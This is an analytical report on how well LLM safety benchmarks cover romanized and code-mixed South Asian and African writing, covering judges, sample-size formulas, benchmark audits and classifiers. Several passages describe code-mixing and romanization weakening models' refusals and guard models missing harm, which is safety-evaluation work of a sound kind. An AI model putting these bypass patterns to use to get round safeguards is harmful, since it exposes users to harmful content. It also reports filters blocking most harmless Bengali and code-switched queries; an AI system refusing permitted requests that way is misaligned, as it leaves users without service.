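A model can also produce harmful text without understanding the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%. It sometimes repeated a prompt word for word, so some replies may have counted as harmful because they repeated an ethnic insult.

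Some of the comprehension labels are doubtful. They imply that GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which isn't believable. The model refused 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators probably marked most of those prompts as not understood, although they must have treated Gemini's refusals differently. A short refusal gives a reader little evidence of what the model understood.

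Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, an account of a volunteer research project, reports similar confusion in code-mixed text. The team gave Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model, harmful prompts in English mixed with Hindi or Romanian. The model refused 66% of the prompts. About 30% of its replies were "confused": they were incoherent, were in the wrong language or treated the prompt as text to translate. In a test with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, these confused replies would count as safe, bringing the safe total to 96%.

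That leaves about 4% of replies that were clearly harmful. If a later model understood the confusing prompts, its rate of harmful replies could be from 4% (if it refused them all) to 34% (if it answered them all). After the team fine-tuned the model on harmful English data, confused replies rose to 44–45%. The account omits the number of prompts and the rate of confusion on unmixed ones, so it doesn't establish that mixing caused the confusion.

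Poor comprehension may also lower scores for stereotyping. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Safety Alignment Illusion*, introduced INCLUDE, a set of 2,604 prompts about Indian stereotypes in English, Hinglish and four Indian languages. For open models, the test leaves a gap in a sentence and measures how surprising the model finds a stereotyped word and an opposite one. The loss, L, is the average surprise per token:

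score = max(0, L(opposite) − L(stereotype))

A high score means that the model gave the stereotype a higher probability than the alternative. The average was lowest in Hinglish, at 1.30, against 1.40 in English and 1.46 in Bengali, among the six languages tested. But a model that can't follow a Hinglish sentence may give both words about the same probability, which produces a score near zero. Bhatnagar also suggests that the low scores may reflect a shortage of code-switched training data. One of the six open models was GPT-2, an English model from 2019, so poor comprehension is a plausible explanation for the low Hinglish average.

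Bhatnagar's paired statistical tests gave the opposite result, with significantly less bias in English than in Hinglish. The score can produce this contradiction because it replaces negative differences with zero. Suppose the differences for three sentences are 4, −3 and −3 in English, and 1.2 each in Hinglish. The average score is then 1.33 in English and 1.20 in Hinglish, so English looks more biased. But Hinglish has the higher difference in two of the three sentences, and if the negative values are kept, the average is −0.67 in English and still 1.20 in Hinglish. Hinglish's low average score is therefore not good evidence that models stereotype less in it.

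### One request in every written form

A sound test should present the same intent in each form people use. If each version differs from the next in only one way, the test can also show which change affects the model. Here is a harmless example.

| Version | Sentence | What changes from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| English | The school will stay closed tomorrow. | |
| Hindi in Devanagari | कल विद्यालय बंद रहेगा। | Language, with its usual script |
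| Romanized by a program | Kal vidyalay band rahega | Script |
| Typed by a native writer | Kl vidyalay bnd rhega | Spelling |
| Hinglish by the same writer | Kl school bnd rhega | Mixing |

Comparing English and Hinglish directly would combine all of these changes. A test of Arabizi should also include spellings with and without digits.

Software that romanizes text automatically can't replace native writers when building a test. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) tested programs that identify the language of romanized text. Depending on their training data, the programs were right on 82.2–90.5% of naturally written examples and 87.2–93.1% of automatically romanized ones. A test built from automatically romanized text would therefore overstate these programs' accuracy on real messages.

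Software can also make a task harder. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bengali dialects, models did worse on text romanized under each of three schemes. When the researchers used a program to convert the text back to Bengali script, only 2–14% of the texts matched the originals exactly, and the models' results hardly recovered. The study's conclusion that romanization destroyed information is too broad, because a person can often tell from context which word was meant even when a program can't.

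Artificially mixed text has similar problems. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing research, warns that grammatical rules may not capture how people switch languages. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) lists features that its word-substitution method misses, including irregular switching points, varied spelling and each speaker's style. Language models also write unnatural mixed text. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* found that models often put Devanagari script into Hindi-English messages and used bookish constructions in Bengali-English ones.

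Mixed prompts with the same ratio of two languages aren't necessarily equivalent. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split each of 190 harmful English prompts into an instruction (such as "write a guide") and a harmful activity, then translated one part at a time into Spanish or Chinese. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the instruction was in Spanish than when the activity was. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was less than 1 point. The activity was usually longer, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the difference. A test should still record which parts of each prompt are in which language.

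To get natural wording, organisers could give native writers a description of a situation instead of a sentence to translate. Using several writers for each form would capture differences in spelling and mixing. But writers working from a description may differ in how explicit they make a threat, and the model may respond to that difference instead of the language. A second native speaker should therefore compare the versions and correct differences in intent or strength.

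Translation also needs this kind of check. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They concluded that literal translation isn't enough and noted that English names left in translated prompts can accidentally create mixed-language text.

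### Harmless controls and separate labels

Harmless controls show whether a model can use a form of writing and whether it refuses prompts because they are harmful. They should have the same subjects, vocabulary and spelling as the harmful prompts. *RUAB*, the Roman Urdu benchmark, has no harmless controls. *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's (2026) other benchmark for the same 12 languages, has 125 among its 500 prompts, but native speakers translated the prompts only into native scripts.

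A test must record separately whether each reply refuses, whether it gives usable harmful help, and whether it shows that the model understood the request. The labels must be able to overlap, because models sometimes give a warning followed by partial or suggestive harmful instructions, as Vij and colleagues saw in several languages, including Swahili and Telugu. *TukaBench*, by contrast, allows only one of its three labels per reply.

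Labelling instructions also need to describe what a refusal looks like in each language. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. They also added an "N.A." label for edge cases. Incoherent replies were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, so having to label every reply "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would have affected those languages most.

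A refusal often doesn't show whether the model understood the request, so the test should check comprehension in a separate conversation. Nawal and colleagues did this by asking models to summarise requests in English. Open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters recovered the meaning of 60.1–92.9% of requests in languages with less training data. A wrong summary may reveal a comprehension problem that a refusal would hide, though a model might read a request more carefully when summarising it than when answering it.

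Researchers shouldn't simply discard prompts that a model failed to understand. If romanization made the indirect prompts unreadable but left the blunt ones clear, the remaining prompts would be easier to recognise as harmful, so the filtered comparison could miss much of the loss in safety. Zhou and colleagues therefore used filtering only as an extra check. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified both parts of 70.4% of their prompts. Restricting the analysis to those prompts changed the gap in refusals from 5.3 to 4.6 points for Spanish and from 5.3 to 6.0 points for Chinese.

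Technical settings can also create false differences. In the same study, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's replies, with a spread of 6.8 points between prompt versions. Raising the limit to 4,096 reduced truncation to 0.8% for Gemini. *IndicJR* allowed only 256 tokens, so some replies may have ended before the JSON was complete. Because scripts differ in how many tokens they need, the same limit can cut off more replies in one script than in another.

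A test's system prompt and tool descriptions should also match those of the real product. When Nawal and colleagues translated both into the user's language, commercial models opened web pages for harmful requests more often in every language tested. A test that kept them in English could make a fully localised product look safer than it is.

### Human checks on the judge

An LLM judge that is less accurate in one form can create a gap between forms or hide one. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts in both English and Hinglish. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Hinglish, and it wrongly labels 2% of harmless replies as harmful in each. The measured harmful rates would be 19.6% in English and 13.6% in Hinglish, although the model was equally unsafe in both.

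Native speakers should therefore check a random sample of replies in every language and script, without seeing the judge's label. In *TukaBench*, the judge agreed with native speakers far more often in Swahili than in Amharic, which an average across languages would have hidden. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that combined its two languages into a single figure for agreement with expert graders and did not report them separately.

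LLM judges are usually better at identifying refusals than harmful help. Zhou and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 185 replies. The judges matched the human labels on 182 and 183 replies for refusal, and on 178 and 177 for harmful help. In an earlier pilot, switching judges changed the measured rate of harmful replies from 6.4% to 17.4%, but comparisons between prompt versions changed much less. This is a good reason to use one judge throughout a study and to avoid comparing harmful rates from different studies. These tests used English, Chinese and Spanish, and judges may well be less reliable on romanized text.

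Random judging errors can also exaggerate inconsistency. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that safety labels in *IndicSafe* agreed across all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If models behaved identically in every language and the judge randomly mislabelled 16% of replies, all 12 labels would be expected to agree for about 12% of prompts (0.84¹²). A human check of 3,000 replies gave a kappa of 0.64 (0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect), so judging errors could account for much of the inconsistency.

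Fluency and similarity scores can't replace native readers. Sharma and colleagues used automatic scores to measure how similar romanized replies were to the English text they were based on. Qwen3.5-35B got a perfect 1.00 when it returned the English text unchanged instead of writing romanized Telugu, while its real romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. An LLM judge also did badly, giving one reply 10.4 out of 12 when a native speaker gave it 3. Only one native speaker rated each language, so the human scores are also somewhat uncertain.

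### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts in Devanagari and 80% in romanized Hindi. A test that uses different prompts for each form needs about 199 per form to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, at the usual 5% significance level. The formula is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives (0.990 + 0.421)² ÷ 0.01, or about 199.

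Pairing means testing the same requests in both forms. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, however they are written, and pairing removes much of that variation from the comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives this formula for the number of pairs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

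The correlation ρ measures how closely the model's behaviour on a request in one form matches its behaviour on the same request in the other form. The next table applies the formula to the same drop from 90% to 80%.

| Correlation | Refused only in Devanagari | Refused only when romanized | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 8% | 196 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2% | 102 |
| 0.67, the maximum here | 10% | 0% | 71 |

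With no correlation, pairing gives almost no advantage. (The 196 differs from 199 only because the formulas use different approximations.) At a correlation of 0.5, the test needs about half as many requests. Kotawala found a similar saving in 40 comparisons between models on shared questions, where an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Answers to two spellings of a request may be more or less correlated than two models' answers to the same question, so a small pilot should estimate ρ first.

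The usual analysis for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains for language systems. The test uses only the requests on which the two results differ. Of the 71 pairs in the last row of the table, only about seven would differ, too few for the formula to be reliable. Using an exact version of the test and collecting some extra pairs is safer.

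Changes in the rate of harmful answers are often smaller than changes in refusals, so detecting them often takes a much larger sample. Without pairing, detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 prompts per form. A test with 200 prompts could reliably detect a 10-point drop in refusals but would usually miss this rise, so a result of no significant increase would not show that the model was equally safe.

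These sample sizes apply to each model and language separately. If researchers test ten languages and want to limit the chance of even one false alarm, a simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the required sample from 102 pairs to about 173 per language. Publishing only the average across languages would avoid the need for a larger sample, but would hide differences such as those between Urdu and Tamil in *IndicJR*.

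Extra replies or spellings also don't count as entirely new prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of replies per question in its sample-size formula, because asking again reduces the randomness in a model's answers. Asking again doesn't broaden the set of questions, though. For example, if five people each write the same 100 requests and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 167 independent ones. The extra spellings still help show how much a model's behaviour depends on the writer.

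## Why is everyday South Asian and African writing rarely included in safety tests?

The usual ways of building a safety test produce standard text by default, and few of the people who fund, publish or rely on these tests ask for anything else. Translation, cost and the lack of a fixed spelling also make everyday writing harder to include, but some teams have overcome each of these obstacles with modest resources. The absence is easier to show for mixed text than for romanized text, because the two main surveys don't count scripts.

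### What the surveys counted

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. They expected these venues to be more linguistically diverse than others. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety" and excluded the 28% of results unrelated to language model safety. Of the remaining papers from 2024, 118 studied only English, and 35 studied another language or several languages.

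Yong and colleagues describe a gap that widened from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Most of that increase reflects the growth of the whole field, since the share of English-only papers barely changed, from 81% in 2020–2022 to 77% in 2024.

Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Swahili and Telugu appeared mainly in papers that covered many languages, which have little room to examine how people write any one of them. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied.

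The search terms would have missed papers on hate speech that use neither word. The count also stops before 2026, when most of the studies of Hinglish, Roman Urdu and romanized Bengali came out. There is therefore more research on this kind of writing than these numbers suggest, but few of the tests that developers routinely use include it.

In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) scored 27 safety benchmarks and 10 general-ability benchmarks on nine features. They gave 0 if a feature was absent or minimal, 1 if it was partial and 2 if it was systematic. Two of the features apply only to safety benchmarks.

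| Feature | Safety benchmarks, average | Ability benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|
| Results broken down by language | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Scarcity of data acknowledged or addressed | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Text that originated in the language | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Content designed for the culture | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Wrong refusals and false positives measured | 0.93 | – |
| Locally derived categories of harm | 0.81 | 0.25 |
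| Involvement of native speakers | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Readiness for use in real products | 0.78 | – |
| Dialect and code-switching | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Dialect and code-switching came last in both groups. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks scored zero on it, and only three scored 2. Those three are *SGToxicGuard* and *RabakBench*, both from Singapore, and CSRT, the set of synthetic attacks that can mix up to ten languages. The three safety benchmarks devoted mainly to South Asian languages all scored zero. So did every benchmark of general ability in Indian or African languages, so the omission isn't limited to safety research.

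*AfriHate*, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, scored 1. Its makers built a language identifier that could handle mixed posts, but they didn't compare results on mixed and unmixed text.

These scores are rough. One author assigned them all, and when the other rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two agreed poorly on dialect and code-switching (a kappa of 0.21). They then made the definitions more precise and reapplied them to every benchmark. A bigger problem for romanized text is that the scoring rules don't cover script. A benchmark could score 2 without any romanized sentences, so probably fewer than nine of the 27 include Hinglish or Arabizi as people type it.

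The audit also leaves out some tests that do include everyday South Asian or African writing, most notably HateCheck, whose Hindi version is in Latin letters. Still, a well-known safety benchmark is unlikely to include any such writing.

### What current benchmarks and companies report

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes a benchmark that updates automatically as governments pass new rules. It covers English and, through machine translation, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The 2024 version was only in English but got some of its variety from stylised imitations of dialect. The new version replaced these with prompts in the voices of invented people.

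Safety scores in this benchmark run from 0 (the model fully complied) to 1 (it refused). For the twelve models that scored below 1, the average was only 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone. English makes up a quarter of the four-language score, so the average drop in the other three languages is slightly larger, about 0.04. The largest drop, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is 0.16 rather than 0.12. All three languages have standard spelling and plenty of text online, so the small average gap is weak evidence about Hindi and even weaker about Hinglish.

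Companies' documents often don't show which languages they tested. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published system reports, in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

Those reports date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a different problem, which is that its sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks name no languages. The main tests of harmful requests use difficult examples based on real conversations, with results grouped by type of harm. Real conversations may well include Hinglish and Arabizi, but a reader can't tell how much the tests included or whether the model did worse on it. The card also describes significant gains in recognising implicit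 signs of self-harm, but an overall gain doesn't show improvement in mixed Roman Urdu, where earlier models missed more such signs than in English.

Developers sometimes use a test of another ability as a stand-in for a multilingual safety test. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the multilingual test of a guard model is a knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages, which OpenAI acknowledges doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies content. Abdullahi and colleagues later found that one version of the model was much worse at judging conversations in African languages than in English, a weakness that could easily go unnoticed in an exam score.

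Government tests have covered more African and South Asian languages. The joint test reported by Vij and colleagues included Swahili and Telugu, but it used translated prompts, which mixed languages only by accident.

### Is translation to blame?

Translation is the most obvious cause, because the Hindi version of an English prompt is normally standard Hindi in Devanagari. *MultiJail*, for example, consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages. Even translations into standard text can contain many errors. *LinguaSafe*, another benchmark, started with errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and reduced the rate to 12% by having language models adapt the text and people correct it.

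Mustafa and Wu's scores suggest that translation is not the main reason benchmarks lack mixed text. If it were, mixed text should be much more common in benchmarks that native speakers wrote, but the difference is small. Of the seven safety benchmarks that got full marks for text that originated in the language, four (57%) scored zero for dialect and code-switching. Of the other 20, 14 (70%) scored zero. With so few benchmarks, that difference could easily be chance.

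Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in *BengaliMoralBench* by hand, on subjects as local as the etiquette of power cuts, yet the benchmark still scored zero. People who write for a dataset may use the careful language they learned at school unless someone asks them to write as they text, and most instructions ask for clean prompts. So although translation explains why many benchmarks contain only standard text, replacing translators with native writers wouldn't be enough to change that.

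### One language, one row

An average score across languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues recalculated the results of a 2024 test in which Vicuna, an early open model, had an average harmlessness score of 69 across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. PaLM-2, an older Google model, had a lower average than ChatGPT (82 against 86), but its lowest score in any language was higher (70 against 63).

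Most multilingual safety benchmarks now avoid this. In the audit, 19 of the 27 gave a full breakdown by language, and the seven that scored zero on this measure each cover only one language, so they had nothing to break down. But a breakdown by language doesn't show differences within a language, such as those between scripts. A benchmark with a row for Hindi can meet the audit's highest standard even if every prompt is in Devanagari. If it also included romanized prompts and averaged the results, the Hindi score could hide a failure on them, just as Vicuna's average hid the Bengali failure.

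Research about the gap also counts languages by giving each one a single code. Yong and colleagues' chart of studied languages, for example, has a point for Hindi and another for Arabic but none for Hinglish or Arabizi. Makers of guard models count languages the same way when they advertise coverage.

Measuring a benchmark's coverage by its number of languages gives researchers a reason to add a new language instead of another way of writing an old one. A team with money for one more set of prompts can go from nine languages to ten by adding Thai, but adding Hinglish to a benchmark that already has Hindi and English leaves the number at nine. Nobody has shown that teams reason this way, but it fits Yong and colleagues' finding that researchers mostly study non-English languages many at a time. They suggest that reviewers may prefer papers with many languages to papers about one.

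They also found that papers on a single non-English language were more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops rather than main conferences (25% versus 17%), and they take this as a sign of a higher barrier. The evidence is weak because at most 49 papers in the sample could be about a single non-English language, so the difference amounts to a few papers.

### Spelling, private messages and money

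Romanized text is harder to check because it has no standard spelling. A reviewer can't look up whether *krna* is a mistake or a normal way to type *karna*, and a program that removes duplicates may treat two spellings of one question as two questions. But a test doesn't need uniform spelling. HateCheck, for example, has a usable Hindi version in Latin letters.

Lack of access to real messages is a more serious obstacle, at least for researchers outside AI companies. Most romanized and mixed writing is in private chats, which researchers can't collect without consent and often couldn't publish anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, already bases tests on its users' conversations, so it could in principle select the Hinglish ones and report the results for them separately. Organisations that run a chatbot can do the same on a smaller scale, as Khullar and colleagues did with questions to a maternal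 health service.

Researchers without such access can ask people to write new prompts. *AraSafe* collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries. About two-thirds of the speakers came from Egypt, so even a large collection can represent some regions poorly.

Native writers and annotators cost money. *AfriHate* involved more than 20 institutions and outside funding. *RTP-LX*, a test of toxic language in 28 languages, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. At those rates, 1,000 Hinglish prompts would cost about $1,600 to $4,500 if each took five minutes. If three people then spent a minute each labelling every reply from ten models, that would cost about $9,500 to $27,000 more, and much of the work would have to be repeated for the next generation of models.

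Unreliable LLM judges add to the problem mainly by making the cost of human labelling hard to avoid. In *RTP-LX*, the small model Gemma 2B labelled up to 40% of harmless texts as toxic, while Llama Guard made almost no such mistakes. A team that can't trust its judge on mixed text has to either pay people to label the replies or publish results that may be wrong. Many teams choose the second option, which is cheaper, so poor judges have weakened tests more than they have prevented them.

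A company that trains leading models could afford these sums, even if a student project could not. A general shortage of skilled native speakers doesn't explain the gap in safety tests either. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks in the audit focus on languages with little digital text, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. People with the skills to build safety tests in these languages have often been building other kinds of tests. Members of Masakhane, an African research community, worked on both *AfriHate* and *AfriQA*, a question-answering benchmark, but Mustafa and Wu note that the two belong to largely separate literatures.

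### Who asks for such tests

Singlish, Singapore's local variety of English, mixes in words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Test makers in Singapore face the same difficulties with informal writing and automatic judges, but they produced two of the three benchmarks with the highest score for dialect and code-switching. Mustafa and Wu attribute this to Singlish's status as a recognised national vernacular and to government investment in AI safety. They found no comparable safety benchmark for South Asia or West Africa.

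The Singaporean results also show that such tests are worth having, because their results can be unexpected. In *RabakBench*, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 79% on Singlish but 2% on Tamil. Its makers evaluated it only in English, and Singlish is close enough to English for the model to handle. Mixed writing can therefore be easier for a model than writing in a single language, and a developer who assumed otherwise would have looked for the problem in Singlish instead of Tamil.

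Many people in India write romanized text, so a lack of users can't explain why the audit has nothing similar for India. Regulation may explain part of it. The latest version of *AIR-BENCH Live* added 21 risk categories based on 31 clauses from laws and official guidance. Seventeen clauses came from the United States, six from China, and the rest from Canada, the EU, the UK, the OECD and international commitments on AI safety. None came from a South Asian or African country. A benchmark built this way tests for harms that concern the governments it follows, so it will cover harms related to caste or Kenyan ethnic politics only if those governments mention them.

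The link between law and language is weaker. None of the benchmark's clauses came from Japanese law, yet Japanese is one of its four languages, and adding Hindi would require little more than another round of machine translation. No law appears to stop companies from testing Hinglish, and none of the evidence here shows that a law has made them do it. The argument that outside pressure is the main cause relies largely on Singapore, one small, wealthy country with an unusual commitment to this kind of research.

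### The Kazakh-Russian exception

*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) shows that a team can include mixed text without much money or a dedicated government programme. The team built a safety benchmark of 8,169 questions for Kazakhstan, where people often switch between Kazakh and Russian within a sentence. They started with a Chinese dataset, translated it into English and then into Kazakh and Russian, and replaced foreign names and events with local ones. They also wrote new questions about sensitive subjects in Kazakhstan and Russia.

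The instructions for the translation stage emphasised correct grammar and the norms of each language, so the translations were in standard language. Goloburda and colleagues added the mixed prompts separately. They randomly chose 500 pairs of direct harmful questions with the same meaning in Kazakh and Russian, then combined each pair into one mixed question of the kind people in Kazakhstan would use. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to each version.

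| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.0 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| YandexGPT | 13.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Mixing Kazakh and Russian made Llama clearly less safe than it was in either language alone. GPT-4o and Claude's results on mixed prompts fell between their Kazakh and Russian results, while YandexGPT, from a Russian company, gave its fewest unsafe replies to mixed prompts. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that YandexGPT may have understood the mixed prompts poorly and answered vaguely. They offer a similar explanation for GPT-4o and Claude's low rates of unsafe replies in Kazakh. The test can't confirm either explanation because it counts refusals, warnings and harmless general information all as safe.

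GPT-4o judged every reply, including its own. It matched human labels on about 90% of Kazakh replies and 91% of Russian ones, but Goloburda and colleagues report no such check for mixed prompts. An error rate of 9 or 10% is higher than most of the rates in the table, so only Llama's increase is large enough to take seriously. The benchmark also can't show the effect of romanization, because people in Kazakhstan normally write both languages in Cyrillic.

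The most useful comparison for explaining this omission is an Arabic benchmark from some of the same researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025) reports that the team also translated the Chinese dataset into Arabic through English, adapted names and events, and added about 3,000 questions specific to Arabic language and culture. The paper discusses the variety of Arabic dialects but not Arabizi.

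Two closely related projects used nearly the same method, but only one is known to have added a set of mixed prompts. Translation, the lack of a standard for mixing, and doubts about the judge didn't prevent the addition, and the 500 prompts were only a small part of the work. The difference seems to be that the Kazakh-Russian team treated mixing as part of the problem from the start, probably because several of its members came from a place where people routinely mix languages.

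### Could strong models manage without dedicated tests?

A developer might argue that safety tests don't need to cover every way of writing, because a model that understands Hinglish as well as English should recognise the same dangers in both. The developer might add that each generation of models understands more, that nobody tests every English dialect or typing error, and that testing every mixture of the world's languages would be impossible.

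There is some evidence that safety training carries over to code-mixed prompts. GPT-4o and Claude held up in mixed Kazakh and Russian. In *TukaBench*, GPT-5.2 refused harmful prompts in African languages mixed with English as often as it refused them in English. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses most jailbreak attempts in a test where half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That is evidence that safety training can generalise to new attack strategies, although handling new spellings is a different challenge.

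The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested were much less cautious with harmful Hindi requests in Latin letters than with the same words in Devanagari. Informal language can also weaken safeguards without a change of script. *IndoSafety*, an Indonesian benchmark, found that models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages.

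Near-perfect scores on existing tests don't settle whether models handle everyday South Asian and African writing safely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in *AIR-BENCH Live* because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models, so the scores don't show how the models themselves would have behaved. Such scores also depend on the filters recognising the prompts, and several guard models could barely recognise hateful romanized Hindi.

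Better models also wouldn't fix a filter that blocks harmless writing because it looks unusual. Some filters reject text that a language model predicts poorly, on the theory that attacks tend to look strange. In CSRT's tests, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones. CSRT's mixtures are much stranger than Hinglish, so the filters would probably block a smaller share of ordinary users' queries, but a developer who tested only English would have no reason to suspect a problem.

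The reply is therefore most convincing for the strongest models on mixed text, and least convincing for romanized text, smaller models and filters. Even where it is right, it is a prediction that someone has to check. Checking it doesn't require testing every mixture. Five hundred prompts were enough to expose Llama's weakness in mixed Kazakh and Russian, which its results in each language alone gave no reason to expect.

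## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Training a classifier on the kinds of text it will have to classify has produced the largest measured gains. However, the best results for romanized text come from software-generated prompts, and the best results for text written by people come from Singlish, which needs no change of script. The other remedies are often easier to add, but they help less or block many more harmless messages.

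### Converting the text first

An operator can keep its existing classifier and first convert each message into a more standard form by regularising the spelling, restoring the native script or translating the message into English. The classifier then receives only the converted text, so it can't correct conversion errors.

The first two methods have helped with sentiment analysis. Pant and colleagues cite one study in which regularizing the spelling of romanized Nepali reviews improved their classification, and another in which converting comments back to Devanagari helped multilingual classifiers. The benefit is less clear for general language models. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* compared questions that mixed English with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu and found no clear pattern in whether models understood them better in native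 script or in Latin letters.

Ambiguous spellings such as *pani* ("also" or "water") are a basic difficulty. A program has to infer the meaning from context, and in a mixed message it must also identify which words are English. Slang makes this harder, since a program that translates Sheng could easily mistake *digs* (a house) for the English verb. Names often have a customary Latin spelling that doesn't follow any conversion scheme.

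*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) measured how often translating a post into English changes the label a model gives it. Five language models labelled about 4,500 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated each post into English and labelled the translation. The posts were in Urdu script, Roman Urdu, and Roman Urdu mixed with English. Between 16% and 32% of the labels changed, depending on the model.

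Few of those changes could be newly detected harm. GPT-4o changed 18.0% of its labels, but only 2.4% of posts went from normal to hateful or offensive. The other 15.6% either lost their flag or moved between "hateful" and "offensive". Kara-Isitt and colleagues treat a post flagged only in translation as harm the model missed in Urdu, but a bad translation can also make a harmless post look abusive, and the rate of change doesn't show which label was right.

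The choice of translator also affects the labels. On a subset of 125 posts, three models labelled translations from Google Translate and from NLLB-200, an open translation model. The two sets of labels agreed only 77–86% of the time, so switching translators could change about one verdict in five. Models also refused to translate 29 posts, with GPT-4o responsible for 23 of the refusals. These are a tiny share of the posts, but they are likely to include the most abusive ones, and an operator needs a rule for handling them.

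Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether to translate messages before classifying them. In one study, translation worked better than using the original text in three South Asian languages, but in another it was ineffective for code-mixed posts. Translation also adds delay, because the translator must write out the whole message before the classifier can start. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, translation would add 0.4 seconds for a 40-token message and 10 seconds for a 1,000-token message.

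### Training on every written form

Adding mixed and romanized examples to the training data avoids the conversion step. Kabir and colleagues did this for Bengali with a classifier called BanglaShield. They started from MuRIL, a small language model for Indian languages whose training had included transliterated text, and trained it to label prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. They used 7,172 prompts, each written in Bengali script, mixed and romanized forms.

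They also trained versions on one form at a time. The table shows F1 out of 100, averaged over the four labels.

| Training text | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on romanized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on Bengali script did little to improve scores on romanized Bengali, and vice versa. Training on either mixed text or Bengali script improved scores on the other, probably because most words in the mixed prompts were in Bengali script. Training on all three forms did not lower the score on any of them, so the main drawback is having to obtain the extra text.

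The full version labelled at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in any form. PolyGuard missed 33% in Bengali script and 60% when they were romanized. IndicGuard, a guard model for ten Indian languages, missed 30% and 63%, and Llama Guard 3 missed 57% and 52%.

This comparison greatly favours BanglaShield. Its training and test prompts came from the same six collections, while the general guards were tested on unfamiliar material. Almost a quarter of the "unsafe" prompts were offensive but didn't ask for harmful help, so a guard designed to catch harmful requests could reasonably let them through.

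The safe prompts are a bigger problem. Of the 698 in the test, 576 were product complaints that a program had put into fixed templates. A classifier could learn to recognise those templates and label everything else unsafe. It would then miss almost no harm in this test but block most ordinary conversation. The results are good evidence that a classifier needs romanized training text, but they do little to show that BanglaShield is ready for real users.

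### Classifiers built for one local variety

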